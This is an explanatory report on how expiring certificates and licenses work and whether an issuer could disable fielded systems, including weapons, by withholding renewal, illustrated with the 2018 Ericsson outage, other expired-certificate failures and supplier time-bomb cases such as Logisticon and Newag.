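# Expiring certificates and license checks as a way to disable systems in the field

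## Certificates, licenses and what happens when they run out

Many computer systems work only while they hold a valid credential, which is a certificate, key or license that another party issued and that expires on a fixed date. Web servers, mobile phone networks, engineering software and some military equipment all depend on such credentials and stop working if no one renews them. This happened by accident in December 2018, when an expired certificate in software from the Swedish company Ericsson cut off mobile phone users in several countries. The issuer, whose signature makes a credential valid, could also cause this on purpose by letting the old credential expire and not signing a new one, referred to here as withheld renewal. The issuer would not need to send the system a command or break into it. If the system is a weapon, or an AI model that an army relies on, the issuer might be able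 to disable part of an armed force this way.

Whether that would work depends on some fairly simple machinery.

### Signatures, certificates and chains

A digital signature uses a pair of keys, which are two large, mathematically linked numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. To sign a file, the owner's computer combines the file with the private key to produce a short string of digits, the signature. Anyone with the public key can test whether the signature matches the file. If one character of the file changes, the test fails. A successful test shows that the holder of the private key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since.

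A certificate is a signed statement that a key belongs to a named party or device. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, 2008), better known as RFC 5280, defines the usual format on the internet. Each certificate contains the holder's name and public key, the issuer's name, a serial number and two dates, "notBefore" and "notAfter", precise to the second. The time between them is the certificate's term. The issuer's signature covers all of these fields, so a holder who edits the second date to gain another year breaks the signature. Only the issuer can produce a certificate with a later date, which gives it the power to withhold renewal.

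A certificate can travel by any route, because it is not secret and every recipient can check its signature and dates. Cooper and colleagues therefore allow issuers to distribute certificates over untrusted networks or offline, for instance on a hardware token. A unit with no network connection can still renew if somebody brings it a new certificate signed by the issuer.

A device cannot store the public key of every issuer, so it stores a few root keys, which its maker or owner installs, and uses them to verify other issuers. The owner of a root key signs a certificate for an intermediate issuer, which signs one for the radio or the server. Every certificate in this chain must be valid at the moment of the check, so one expired certificate in the middle disables everything below it, even if the lower certificates have not expired. The standard procedure treats the root key as the starting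 point of the chain and does not check an expiry date for it, although some software does.

### The check, step by step

When a radio presents its certificate to a base station to join a network, the station applies the standard's four basic tests to each certificate in the chain. Each test relies on an assumption that could be false.

1. The station tests the signature with the issuer's public key. This assumes that only the issuer has the private key and that nobody can forge a signature without it. A thief who copies the private key unnoticed can issue bogus certificates, as Cooper and colleagues warn. The mathematics can also weaken with time. In December 2026 the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They described no immediate threat to the public, and the findings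 leave the newer "post-quantum" standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) untouched. If a weakness ever let outsiders forge the signatures that a fielded system accepts, withheld renewal would lose its force there, because the owner could forge a renewal.

2. The station follows the chain. It matches the issuer named on each certificate with the holder named on the one above, until it reaches a root key in its own memory. This assumes that the stored root key is the right one. An attacker who swaps in a different root key can make the device accept false certificates. So can an owner: an army that is able to install its own root key in its radios and base stations can become its own issuer.

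3. The station compares the two dates with the current time. The standard procedure takes the time as an input, which in practice usually means the device's own clock. A slow clock keeps an expired certificate alive, and a fast one rejects a good certificate early.

4. The station looks for a revocation, that is, a cancellation before the expiry date. The classic method is a signed list of serial numbers, which the issuer publishes every hour, day or week, so the news can take that long to arrive. An online query is faster but needs a working connection at that moment. When the device can find no list that settles the matter, the standard procedure returns the status "undetermined", and the designer has to decide what the device does next.

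The third and fourth tests behave very differently when communications fail. Cutting a base station off from the issuer protects a radio against revocation, because the station never receives the revocation notice, but not against expiry. If the radio has also lost contact, expiry becomes more certain, because the radio can't receive a replacement certificate over the air.

### Why credentials expire at all

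Expiry dates are a security measure, and the people who argue for short terms are not thinking about disabling their customers' systems. *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) is the fullest recent statement of their reasons. It comes from the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body in which certificate issuers and browser makers agree on rules for web certificates.

A certificate records facts that were true when it was issued but may change later. If a web address changes hands, for example, the previous owner still has a key and a valid certificate and can use them to impersonate the site. Issuers also make mistakes, and a certificate issued in error can do harm until it expires. Short terms help when a signature method turns out to be weak, because the certificates that use it expire sooner. The most common worry is theft. A thief can use a stolen key until its certificate expires or until the software checking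 it receives notice that the issuer has revoked it.

Revocation, the second route, works badly on the web. The ballot's sponsors complained that services for checking revocation are slow, sometimes time out, and depend on several parties acting promptly, which they often fail to do. They called validity periods, and their enforcement by the software that checks them, "incredibly reliable". The sponsors were arguing for shorter terms and may have overstated their case, but nobody in that debate had a reason to exaggerate how well expiry would work as an off switch.

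The ballot passed in April 2025 with 25 issuers in favor, none against and five abstaining. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, the four browser makers that voted, all supported it. The Forum's first rules had allowed terms of 60 months. The limits now stand as follows in the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*:

| Date of issue | Longest term of a public web certificate |
|---|---|
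| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

A certificate's maximum term depends on its date of issue, so longer certificates issued before a deadline keep working until they expire, as Stanford University explains to its web administrators. Some issuers are moving faster than the rules require. Let's Encrypt's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* (2025) sets out the nonprofit issuer's plan to halve its 90-day term by 2028, and its *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026) sets an intermediate step. Let's Encrypt also offers an optional six-day certificate. It advises renewing after about two thirds of the term, which for a 64-day certificate leaves roughly three weeks to fix a failed renewal. Renewing by hand becomes impractical at these terms, so operators automate it, and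 normal operation comes to include a continuous supply of fresh signatures.

These limits do not bind a maker of military radios. They come from CA/Browser Forum requirements that cover only certificates for servers accessible through the internet, and that exclude organizations running their own issuer for internal purposes with a root key that no browser or other software supplier distributes. Such a private issuer can choose a term of one day, thirty years or no end date at all. For devices with no sensible end date, Cooper and colleagues recommend writing in the last second of the year 9999. They add that an issuer that will not be able to keep track of such a certificate for that long must make sure that no valid chain leads to it once tracking ends, for instance by letting the issuer's own certificate expire. A device with a certificate for life can therefore still depend on the expiry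 date of a certificate higher up the chain.

### Licenses and license servers

A license is a signed permission to run software or hardware. It typically lists the product, the customer or machine, and an end date, and it may cap the number of users or the hours of use. The program contains its maker's public key. When it starts, it checks the license much as the base station checks a certificate. It uses the key to verify the signature, then checks that the license matches the machine, and then checks the end date.

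Large customers often use a license server, a computer that grants, renews and revokes other machines' permission to run. It may be on the maker's premises or the customer's. Each machine gets permission for a limited time and requests a renewal before it expires. A machine that loses contact with the server can keep running until its permission expires and any grace period (extra time the maker allows) ends. A server on the customer's premises usually needs its own license from the maker. If the maker refuses to renew that one license, machines that have never contacted the maker can stop working.

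Licenses and certificates differ in where the check takes place, which affects how easily someone can get around an expiry date. A license check normally runs on the customer's machine, where a skilled owner may be able to set the clock back or remove the check from the program. A certificate check often runs at the other end of a connection, so setting back the clock on a radio with an expired certificate achieves nothing if the base station uses its own clock.

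### Failing closed, failing open, and timestamps

An expired credential causes a check to fail, but the system's designers decide what happens next. A system that fails closed stops or refuses the request, while one that fails open continues, perhaps with a warning.

*Fail secure* and *fail safe* are easy to confuse with failing closed and failing open. NIST defines *fail secure* as shutting functions down in a way that preserves security, even at the risk of some damage, which is close to failing closed. It defines *fail safe* as shutting them down in a way that protects data, property and life, even at the risk of a security breach. This differs from failing open because the safe course depends on the system. For a rescue team's radio it is probably to keep transmitting, while for an armed drone it may be to stop. A designer of military equipment has to choose between the risk that a system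 stops in the middle of a fight and the risk that it keeps working for whoever has captured it.

Whether a signed program still passes its signature check after the certificate expires depends on the design. Companies sign their programs so that a computer can tell a genuine copy from a tampered one. The signing certificate may last only a year or two, while customers run the program for ten. If the computer checked the certificate against today's date, programs would fail once their certificates expired. A trusted timestamp avoids this. According to Microsoft's *Time Stamping Authenticode Signatures*, the signing tool sends the finished signature to a time-stamping service, which adds the time and signs the result with its own key. The tool then attaches this second signature to the program. Years later, a computer can confirm that the certificate was valid on the day of signing and accept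 the program.

The timestamp must be properly formed. Microsoft (2012) found that some of its own files lacked such a timestamp and would lose their trusted status when the signing key expired, in some cases within months. The company decided to re-sign and redistribute all of them, beginning with four security updates. An expired signature on software, or on the weights of an AI model, prevents the software or model from running only if the designer made the device compare the dates with the current date and fail closed.

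### A radio at noon

Suppose a radio's certificate expires at 12:00:00 and the base station fails closed. At 11:59 the radio asks to join the network. The station admits it because the signature is valid, the chain leads to a root key in the station's memory, the station's clock reads a time between the certificate's start and end dates, and the latest revocation list does not include the radio's serial number.

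At 12:01 the operator restarts the radio, and it sends the same request to join the network. The certificate's signature is still valid, its chain still leads to the root key, and its serial number is still not on the revocation list. But the certificate has expired, so the station rejects the request. The radio has power, a good antenna and no fault that a repair shop could find. If a technician loads a new certificate signed by the issuer, the radio can join at the next attempt. If the issuer has not signed one, the radio stays off the network without anyone having sent it an order to stop.

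If the base station fails open, it handles the 11:59 request exactly as before. At 12:01 the date test fails in the same way, but the station logs a warning and lets the radio in. Withholding renewal therefore has no effect beyond that warning. The drawback of failing open is that a stolen radio also gets in, even if the issuer let its certificate lapse because of the theft.

Two details could change the outcome at the station that fails closed. If it checks certificates only when a radio joins, an operator who joined at 11:59 and left the radio on could keep talking all afternoon. And if the station's clock runs two minutes slow, the request at 12:01 succeeds because the clock still reads 11:59.

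## The Ericsson outage of 2018 and other failures from expired credentials

At 04:30 UK time on 6 December 2018, a certificate expired in software that Ericsson had supplied to mobile operators around the world. The software, SGSN-MME, runs the switches at the core of a mobile network, which track each phone's location and control its connection. O2 in Britain lost its data services at that moment, and SoftBank in Japan lost its 4G network nine minutes later. Ericsson apologized the same day in *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018) and named an expired certificate in two versions of the software as the main issue.

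O2 took almost 23 hours to restore full service. The outage hit all 25 million of its direct customers, according to the British communications regulator Ofcom in *O2 network outage* (2019). It also hit customers of companies that resell O2's network. The British total was around 32 million, according to iTnews in *Expired Ericsson cert causes UK and Japan mega outages*. SoftBank's outage lasted from 13:39 to 18:04 local time, according to SoftBank's *Apology for Mobile Communication Service Troubles* (2018), and affected about 30.6 million lines. Ericsson told SoftBank that the same software had failed at the same time at operators in 11 countries.

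The outage also disrupted services that relied on the mobile network. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications found in its review that QR code payments in Japan stopped working, delivery firms that relied on SoftBank phones could not offer their usual service, and customers crowded into SoftBank's shops. The 4G service that failed also carried emergency calls, and phones that fell back on the older 3G network overloaded it. In Scotland, parking meters in Angus council's car parks stopped working, according to TelecomTV's *Ericsson apologises for software fault that brought down cellular networks*.

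### A health check that shut down working switches

According to SoftBank's slides for the ministry, a monitoring function inside each switch reads data about the switch's load and users from an internal database. In the new software version, it did so over a connection encrypted with TLS, the protocol that also protects web pages, and TLS needs a certificate. This certificate had nothing to do with admitting phones to the network. When it expired, the encrypted connection failed and the monitoring function could read nothing. The switch's software treated this as a serious fault and restarted the switch, which could not help because the certificate was still expired.

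The previous version of the software had no certificate. SoftBank's staff explained that someone other than SoftBank had requested the feature, according to *電気通信事故検証会議（第６回）議事要旨* (2019), the minutes of an accident review meeting from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. An expert at the meeting pointed out that the certificate did not need a short term because no outside authority had issued it. A later expiry date would have prevented the outage, and the expert guessed that the engineer who issued the certificate had not thought about it.

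SoftBank's spare equipment did not prevent the outage. The company ran all its switches at once in two centers, Tokyo and Osaka, and either could take over from the other, but every switch had the same software and therefore the same expiry date. SoftBank had installed the new version gradually between 14 March and 26 April 2018, while the old version was still running on other switches. An expiry during those six weeks would probably have left part of the network working, but by December no switch was running the old version.

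### Four hours in Japan, almost 23 in Britain

SoftBank spent more time finding the fault than fixing it. Because the Tokyo and Osaka centers had failed together, the engineers first suspected the transmission links that the centers shared. Alarms from base stations and other equipment around the switches also hid the source of the trouble. The engineers finished disconnecting some of the transmission equipment at 15:04 but saw no improvement. At 15:54, two and a quarter hours into the outage, they traced the fault to the switches. At 16:22 they began loading the older version of the software, which SoftBank kept on a backup server. Service returned in western Japan at 17:35 and in the rest of the country at 18:04.

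Ericsson helped during this work by telling SoftBank that the fault occurred on one particular version. It explained the certificate problem only after service had returned, according to SoftBank's *ソフトウェアに起因する通信事故の発生を踏まえた緊急点検について* (2019), its answers to an emergency inspection by the ministry. SoftBank therefore restored service without knowing that a certificate had expired, and without needing a new signature.

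SoftBank's network was fully back at 18:04 in Japan, which was 09:04 in Britain. O2 had called in its incident team at 04:50 but was still about seven hours away from a successful fix. Ofcom said the search for a fix took around 12 hours because the cause was unusual. O2 then restored services in stages so that returning traffic would not overload the network. It had 2G and 3G running by 21:30 and brought 4G back between 23:30 and 03:12 the next morning. Ofcom did not describe the fix, so it is hard to judge whether O2 could have gone back to older software as early as SoftBank did.

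### Why the tests missed it, and why Ofcom found no breach

O2's contract with Ericsson set conditions for testing and accepting new software, and O2 had standard procedures for those tests, but they did not reveal the certificate's expiry date. The certificate was hardcoded, meaning it was part of the program itself and not a separate file that an operator could open and replace, and nobody had told O2 about it. The Japanese ministry's review found that even the equipment vendor could not view the certificate, and that only one of the vendor's subcontractors could.

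SoftBank's procedures show how a careful operator could miss the problem. It compared the new version's functions with the old one's and tested it in a laboratory under simulated customer traffic, heavy load and continuous operation. It then tried the software on a few live switches before extending it to the rest. The certificate was valid throughout these steps and during nine months of normal service, which would have made the software look increasingly trustworthy.

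British law required O2 to take "all appropriate steps" to protect the availability of its network, so far as possible. Using an outside supplier does not excuse an operator from this duty, and Ofcom expects operators to control their suppliers by contract and check their work rigorously. Ofcom concluded that O2 had done so, with a suitable contract, sound testing procedures, clear lines of responsibility and a quick response on the day. O2's tests were not designed to catch an error of such a "specific and unprecedented nature", and Ofcom did not think further precautions would have been technically or commercially feasible.

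That last finding seems generous. An expired certificate had shut down the Oculus Rift, a consumer headset, only nine months earlier. On 10 December 2018, four days after the outage, SoftBank made it a rule to test software with future dates, so the test can't have been very hard to arrange. O2 just had no reason to think of it. Ofcom did accept that there were lessons to learn with hindsight. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications was sterner with SoftBank, which had by then had three serious accidents in one year. In January 2019 it gave the company a formal warning, *電気通信事故に関する適切な対応及び報告について（指導）* (2019).

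Ofcom raised its expectations of operators, who would have to show that they had asked their suppliers for specific assurances. A supplier should have a policy for using and managing certificates in its software. For critical software, it should also monitor whether its developers follow the policy, document and review any exceptions, and test that the certificates will not bring down a network. Ofcom also added questions about certificate expiry to its scheme for examining operators' security and resilience.

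These assurances come from the supplier, so they protect against a careless supplier but do little against a dishonest one. The guidelines that the Japanese ministry amended in July 2019 rely more on the operator. They recommend that purchase contracts forbid hardcoding certificates in important switch software, so that the operator can read the expiry date at any time. They also recommend that operators test with future dates and keep several generations of older software.

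### Three more expired certificates

Expired certificates have also stopped products whose makers knew much more about their own software. On 7 March 2018 the Oculus Rift, a virtual-reality headset, stopped working because the certificate used to show that its software came from Oculus had expired. In May 2019 the web browser Firefox disabled most of its users' add-ons, small extra programs such as ad blockers. Its maker, Mozilla, signs add-ons to keep out malicious ones, and Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019) explained that the intermediate certificate behind nearly all of those signatures had expired. In May 2023 the expiry of a root certificate affected five models of Cisco's vEdge routers, which use certificates to prove their identity to the controllers that manage them.

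| Failure | What stopped | Time to repair | Did the expiry block the usual repair route? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oculus Rift, March 2018 | Headset software would not start | About 20 hours from first acknowledgement to patch | Yes |
| Ericsson switches, December 2018 | Mobile service, within minutes | Under 4½ hours at SoftBank, almost 23 at O2 | Not at SoftBank, which reloaded older software |
| Firefox add-ons, May 2019 | Most add-ons, over about a day | Under 9 hours to a first fix, 6 to 12 more to reach most users | No, but the fastest route needed a new certificate |
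| Cisco vEdge routers, May 2023 | Links to controllers, and later traffic | Several days for some customers | Yes, for routers that had restarted |

All four systems failed closed, but not all of them stopped working immediately. Firefox checks add-ons about every 24 hours, at a different time for each user, so some people lost theirs immediately and others much later. Mozilla used the delay to send out a quick change suppressing the check in browsers that had not yet repeated it. A vEdge router that had lost contact with its controllers could keep carrying traffic until a timer ran out. A restarted router could not rejoin the network, and Cisco warned customers to avoid policy changes and restarts, although restarting is often the first thing a technician tries.

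Google issued a similar warning when second-generation Chromecasts, which play video on a television, failed in March 2025. *Regarding an issue with Chromecast 2nd gen and Chromecast Audio* (2025) told owners not to reset the devices to factory settings. Owners who had already done so waited longest for a repair. TweakTown's *Google responds to global Chromecast outage with 'don't do this' warning* (2025) blamed an expired certificate, but Google's posts never named the cause, so expiry is only the probable cause.

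### Getting a repair through

A maker that lets a certificate expire may also lose its usual way of sending a fix. Oculus could easily sign a new certificate, but the expired one blocked its normal updates, as the company admitted in posts reproduced in *How To Patch Your Oculus Rift* (Tom's Hardware, 2018). It had to put a patch on its website for owners to install by hand. Accounts of the timing differ. *Oculus has fixed the Rift outage that affected all users (Updated)* (PC Gamer, 2018) quotes a post in which the company's co-founder announced that the Rift was back at about midnight. *Oculus Rifts stop working* (GamesIndustry.biz, 2018) gives the time of the patch as shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern on 8 March, some 20 hours after Oculus first acknowledged the problem.

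Mozilla had more than 15,000 add-ons to rescue, and signing them all again would have taken too long. Mozilla found a shorter way:

1. It issued a new intermediate certificate with the same name and the same public key as the expired one. Every signature that the old certificate had supported was therefore valid under the new one too, and nobody had to change a single add-on.

2. It wrote a small add-on that installed the new certificate in Firefox and made the browser check all the other add-ons again.

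3. It signed this repair add-on using the new certificate, so that Firefox would accept it while still rejecting the rest.

4. It sent the repair out through a system meant for research studies, which browsers contacted every six hours. The ordinary update system was slower.

The first step took hours because Mozilla kept its root key offline in a secure location, as good practice requires, and an engineer had to drive there. The first few certificates were not quite right, and each attempt took an hour or two to test. Mozilla began sending out the repair less than nine hours after learning of the problem. Mozilla's *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result* (2019) counted eight versions of the repair add-on and six new releases of Firefox over the following weeks. Some users lost add-on data, and the repair could not reach very old versions of the browser.

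Cisco's customers had to upgrade their controllers first. Routers that had not been restarted then reconnected by themselves, but they still needed new software before their next restart. If a router had restarted, a technician had to connect to it another way, such as through a cable to its console port. Cisco instructed technicians to set the router's clock back to 5 May 2023, four days before the expiry, wait for the router to recover its identity and reconnect, and then correct the clock. On 13 May Cisco was still revising its upgrade instructions for some customers.

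Some Rift owners also got their headsets working by setting their computers' clocks back, although Oculus advised them to wait for the official repair. In Firefox, an earlier date allowed new add-ons to install but did not clear the ones already marked as unsupported, according to a user's report in Ubuntu's *All plugins disabled due to expired cert* (2019). Mozilla considered changing the date that Firefox used for the check before it settled on a new certificate. With the Cisco routers, a false date was not enough by itself, because the controllers also checked the certificates and needed new software before the routers could reconnect.

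### Finding a hidden date in advance

The simplest test is to set a system's clock forward and see whether anything stops. The Japanese ministry suggests a date such as the planned end of the equipment's working life. *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report* (Saint-Andre and Miller, 2019) recommended much the same to Mozilla, whose test plan had never included an expired certificate. A few Firefox users seem to have run this test by accident. According to the report on Ubuntu's bug tracker, people whose clocks were a day ahead had complained of disabled add-ons before everyone else did.

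An operator can also list every certificate in its equipment and its expiry date. SoftBank did this for its most important equipment within five days of the outage and for everything else by 27 December. The vendor helped by looking for certificates whose dates SoftBank could not read. Such a list can only include certificates that somebody can see, so before the outage neither O2 nor SoftBank could have included Ericsson's.

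Even a complete list doesn't show what will happen when a certificate expires. The Mozilla teams that produced signatures knew their certificate was about to expire, but they believed Firefox ignored the dates because Mozilla had turned off date checks for the lowest certificate in the chain after an earlier incident. Firefox still checked the dates on the intermediate certificate. Saint-Andre and Miller described several teams that each understood part of the system but had not compared their assumptions. Running Firefox with the system clock set past the expiry date would have exposed the mistake.

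The list also has to cover every certificate in the chain. In Cisco's published example, the affected router displayed the status "certificate has expired" next to a certificate with an end date in January 2038. Someone who had recorded only the 2038 date would not have expected a problem in May 2023.

Clock tests can also miss failures. A short test could miss a check that runs once a day, as in Firefox, or one that matters only after a restart, as in the Cisco routers. If another machine makes the check, the tester has to set that machine's clock forward too. Operators also have to repeat the test for every new version, since SoftBank's software had no certificate until an upgrade added one.

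At the Japanese review meeting, one expert pointed out that somebody could write software that goes wrong only on one particular day, such as Christmas. A test with the clock set to the following June would find nothing, and no operator can try every date. Clock tests work well for certificates, which stay expired once they lapse and so show up on any later date, but they are much weaker against a programmer who is trying to hide something.

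### Expired but still accepted

Some designers have changed their minds about letting an expiry date stop a system. According to Cisco, many of its products carry a factory-installed identity certificate that expires ten years after manufacture or on 14 May 2029, whichever comes first. These expiry dates could have disabled a great deal of equipment, much of it on the same day, but Cisco changed its network management software to accept expired identity certificates that are otherwise valid. Customers have to install the new software before their certificates expire so that their equipment can still connect afterward.

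The change covered only one kind of certificate. Cisco included it in release 20.5.1 and all later releases, but a different certificate expired in the vEdge failure of May 2023, and customers had to replace controller software as recent as release 20.11.

SoftBank's switches had restarted because they treated any loss of internal monitoring as an emergency, even though the fault did not affect their ability to handle calls. After the outage, SoftBank asked for a design change and began working on it with the developer. Under the new design, a switch would restart only for faults that threaten the service. For other faults, including an expired certificate in the monitoring function, it would raise a warning and keep running.

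### From accident to refusal

The Ericsson outage is good evidence that a single expiry date in a supplier's software can stop equipment in many countries at once, without a command and without the owners knowing that the date exists. It is weaker evidence that an issuer could disable systems by refusing to renew a credential. The certificate was hardcoded and only new software could replace it, so O2 and SoftBank had no procedure for renewing it and Ericsson had no renewal to refuse. An issuer can refuse renewal only if it normally renews the credential, and an owner who regularly installs new certificates knows that they expire and can usually read the date. O2 lost 12 hours because the expiry surprised it, but such an owner would expect the date and might have weeks to prepare.

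The repair times are also a poor guide to how long a deliberate shutdown would last. All four makers wanted to end their outages. Ericsson told SoftBank which version was failing, Mozilla sent an engineer to fetch a signature from its root key, and Oculus and Cisco wrote new software. An issuer withholding renewal would do none of this, so its customers might be stuck for much longer. But the customers in these cases had not prepared, and one of them still recovered in an afternoon with old software from its own server. An owner who expected a refusal could keep such a copy ready and practice loading it, though this would work only if the old software did not also need a renewed credential.

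## Withheld renewal compared with other ways to switch a system off

An issuer that stops renewing a credential does not always disable the system that uses it. Withheld renewal works only when four conditions hold together:

1. The credential expires while the owner still needs the system.
2. The system fails closed once the credential and any grace period have run out.
3. The owner cannot issue a replacement that the system will accept.
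4. The owner cannot remove the check, or get around it, in time.

Suppose an army buys 200 reconnaissance drones from a foreign company. Each drone checks a 90-day license before takeoff, and only the company can sign a new one. In April the two governments quarrel and the company stops signing. The licenses expire on 1 June, and after that none of the drones can take off.

If any one condition is missing, the drones keep flying. If the licenses last until the end of the following year, or the army has a stock of later ones signed in advance, the fighting may be over before anything expires. If the drones fail open, the pilots see a warning and take off anyway. If the purchase contract gave the army its own signing key, the army signs new licenses itself. If army engineers can remove the license check from the software by the end of May, the refusal has no effect. If they finish later, the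 refusal works only until then, so finishing in August leaves the army without drones for two months.

The definition also requires an issuer that could have renewed and chose not to, which rules out the Ericsson outage and its hardcoded date.

### Revocation, commands, hidden locks and ended support

The drone company has other options. It could revoke the licenses in April instead of waiting for June. It could send each drone a kill switch command. Before delivery, it could have written a hidden lock into the software to stop the drones from starting after a certain date or inside a certain area. Or it could end support by sending no more updates, spare parts or advice, in which case the drones would keep working until something broke.

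The comparison below follows from how each method works, not from any record of its use in war.

| Method | Must a message get through? | Effect of jamming | How selective it is | How to undo it | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld renewal | No | Helps it, by blocking replacements sent by radio | Any credential, but only on its expiry date | Issue a new credential | A date that has passed |
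| Revocation | Yes, to whoever checks the credential | Hinders it | Any credential, at any time | Issue a new credential | A notice signed by the issuer |
| Kill switch command | Yes, to the system itself | Hinders it | Any unit in contact, at any time | Send a second command, unless the first erased something | Perhaps a logged message |
| Hidden lock | No | None on a date lock; a place lock needs a position signal | Whatever the code can detect | Enter an unlock code or load new software | The code itself |
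| Ended support | No | Little | A product or a customer | Resume support | Usually an announcement |

These methods differ most when a system's communications are cut off. An army that fears a kill switch can block the shutdown command by disconnecting its drones from outside networks, but their licenses will still expire. An enemy can also make licenses expire against the issuer's wishes by jamming the renewals.

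Some systems may require a recent revocation list and fail closed without one, which turns revocation into a form of withheld renewal. The list then works as an expiring credential, and the issuer can stop the system by not publishing a new one.

If each drone has its own license, an issuer can choose which drones to disable by withholding renewal. For example, it can renew 170 licenses and let 30 lapse. But the drones stop only when their licenses expire, so the issuer cannot ground those 30 on the morning of an attack unless their licenses happen to run out then. A hidden lock is even less flexible, because its author has to choose the trigger before delivery, perhaps years before anyone knows what the dispute will be about.

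Ended support is the mildest of the five. A drone still flies as before the day after its support ends. The term can be misleading, though, when a maker drops a product by sending one last update that disables it. internetcases' *Case shows the surprising narrowness of a key hacking statute definition* reports that owners of the Sony Dash, a small internet-connected screen, brought a class action over an update that made the device useless. That update was closer to a kill switch command, and an owner who had blocked it would have kept a working screen.

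### Logisticon and Revlon

The best-known deliberate shutdown by a software supplier took place in October 1990. The cosmetics company Revlon had hired Logisticon, a small California firm, to write inventory software for its warehouses under a $1.2 million contract. Revlon said the software never worked properly. On 9 October it told Logisticon that it wanted to cancel and would withhold further payments until the faults were fixed. In the early hours of 16 October, Logisticon dialed into Revlon's computers and disabled the software (*Revlon Business Halted After Software Repossessed By Phone*, The Seattle Times, 1990).

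The shutdown idled two distribution centers for three days, and Revlon sent hundreds of workers home. Within hours, Logisticon's president faxed Revlon that his company had been "forced into using the only leverage available" and could restore the systems a few hours after an agreement on payment. Logisticon restored them on 19 October, under what the president called some pressure. The companies were disputing $180,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Revlon Settles Suit With Software House* (1991). Gitter (1993), in *Self-Help Remedies for Software Vendors*, valued the delayed deliveries at $20 million, more than 100 times as much. The companies settled on undisclosed terms.

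Logisticon shut down Revlon's system with a kill switch command, not by letting a credential expire. The shutdown needed a working telephone line, so Revlon could have prevented it by unplugging a modem on the evening of 15 October. The case still shows how much leverage a minor supplier can have over a large customer. The supplier would have had the same leverage if it had let a license lapse.

### Dates that suppliers left in the code

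Several American suppliers have set software to stop working on a certain date instead of disabling it by phone. North Texas Preventative Imaging, a medical scanning company in Dallas, demanded a refund from the supplier of its image-processing software after a dispute. The supplier asked it to sign a new license agreement and warned that the software would otherwise stop on 31 January 1996. The original software had no time limit, but the supplier had added one through a routine update disk, which the customer loaded without knowing what was on it. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas described the dispute in *Shaw v. Toshiba America Information Systems, Inc.* (1999), a later case about faulty disk controllers.

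*The Danger With Time Bombs* (Grosdidier, 2011) describes a customer that discovered a hidden date lock in its software before the date arrived and obtained an extension. The customer also sued, and the court barred the supplier from withholding the disks that reset the clock, which amounted to ordering a renewal. Once the customer knew about the lock, the case came close to withheld renewal, because the software would have expired and stopped working without a fresh disk, and the customer apparently had none of its own.

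A New Jersey case from the same period involved a similar arrangement that the buyer said it knew nothing about. Gomar Manufacturing alleged that its supplier had hidden a trigger date in a computer-controlled laminating machine and that the machine would malfunction unless someone kept moving the date forward. The machine failed repeatedly in November 1995, during a dispute over payment. If the allegations were true, the supplier could stop the machine by doing nothing, as in withheld renewal, but Gomar could not have asked for a renewal because it didn't know about the date.

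In a third case, a consultant hid a counter in a New York law firm's program that stopped the program at claim number 56789. The firm had paid in full six months earlier. According to Lexplug's *Werner, Zaroff, Slotnick, Stern & Askenazy v. Lewis*, the court concluded that the consultant hoped to be hired again to repair the damage. This was a hidden lock with no renewal option, and the firm paid another consultant $7,000 to get past it.

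### The Newag trains

Lower Silesian Railways, an operator in southwestern Poland, ran 11 Impuls trains built by the Polish manufacturer Newag and maintained by another company, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS). Several trains developed faults that SPS could not explain, so it hired three members of Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security researchers. They got the trains running again after analyzing the software for two months, according to *Polish hackers repair trains deliberately blocked by manufacturer*, from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

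The researchers reported undocumented locks in the code. According to Rollingstock World's *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*, one lock stopped a train that had spent time at an independent workshop, and another stopped a train after a million kilometers. Techdirt's *Train Maker Sues Hackers For Exposing Dodgy Efforts To Make Train Repairs* adds that the workshop lock used a GPS tracker and that another lock responded to replacement parts without a Newag-approved serial number.

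If these findings are right, the trains had hidden locks. The workshop lock worked without anyone at Newag sending a message or making a decision on the day, and it targeted customers who took their repairs elsewhere. It also made SPS look incompetent for failures it had not caused. RAILTARGET reported that more than half of the operator's trains were out of service and that SPS faced a contractual penalty of several thousand złoty a day. Newag attributed the stoppages to a "safety system", which the 20,000 pages of documentation reportedly did not mention.

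Newag denies the allegations and calls them slander and part of a smear campaign by competitors, according to The Tech Tribune's *Polish Hackers Fix Sabotaged Trains, Face Lawsuits from Railway Giant Newag*. It has sued both SPS and the researchers. A copyright case seeking almost six million złoty, about €1.4 million, opened on 28 August 2024. Woźniak reported in *Newag admits* that the company had conceded that the researchers did not modify the trains' software. This makes it harder to argue that the researchers installed the locks, but it does not establish who did or why.

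About two years after the researchers went public, Newag had claims before two courts, including for copyright violations and unfair competition. SPS was preparing a counterclaim for an apology and the cost of the idle trains, and Polish prosecutors and antitrust authorities had taken up the matter. It is unclear whether any court has since ruled on the locks.

### A machine tool that needs a code every 800 hours

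An arrangement used by Haas Automation, an American machine tool maker, fits the definition much better. According to a customer's complaint, Haas machines locked after 800 hours of use unless the owner entered a code from a Haas distributor, which allowed another 800 hours. The distributor gave out the code only if the customer was up to date with payments, and a customer who had paid in full could get a permanent one. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California summarized these allegations in *Swearingen v. Haas Automation, Inc.* in November 2009, without deciding whether they were true.

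By that account, the code is a credential that expires after a certain number of hours of use. The machine won't run without a valid code, and the owner cannot generate one. Nothing in the complaint suggests that the owner could remove the lock either. Haas's distributors could therefore stop a machine without touching it, by not answering a request for a new code.

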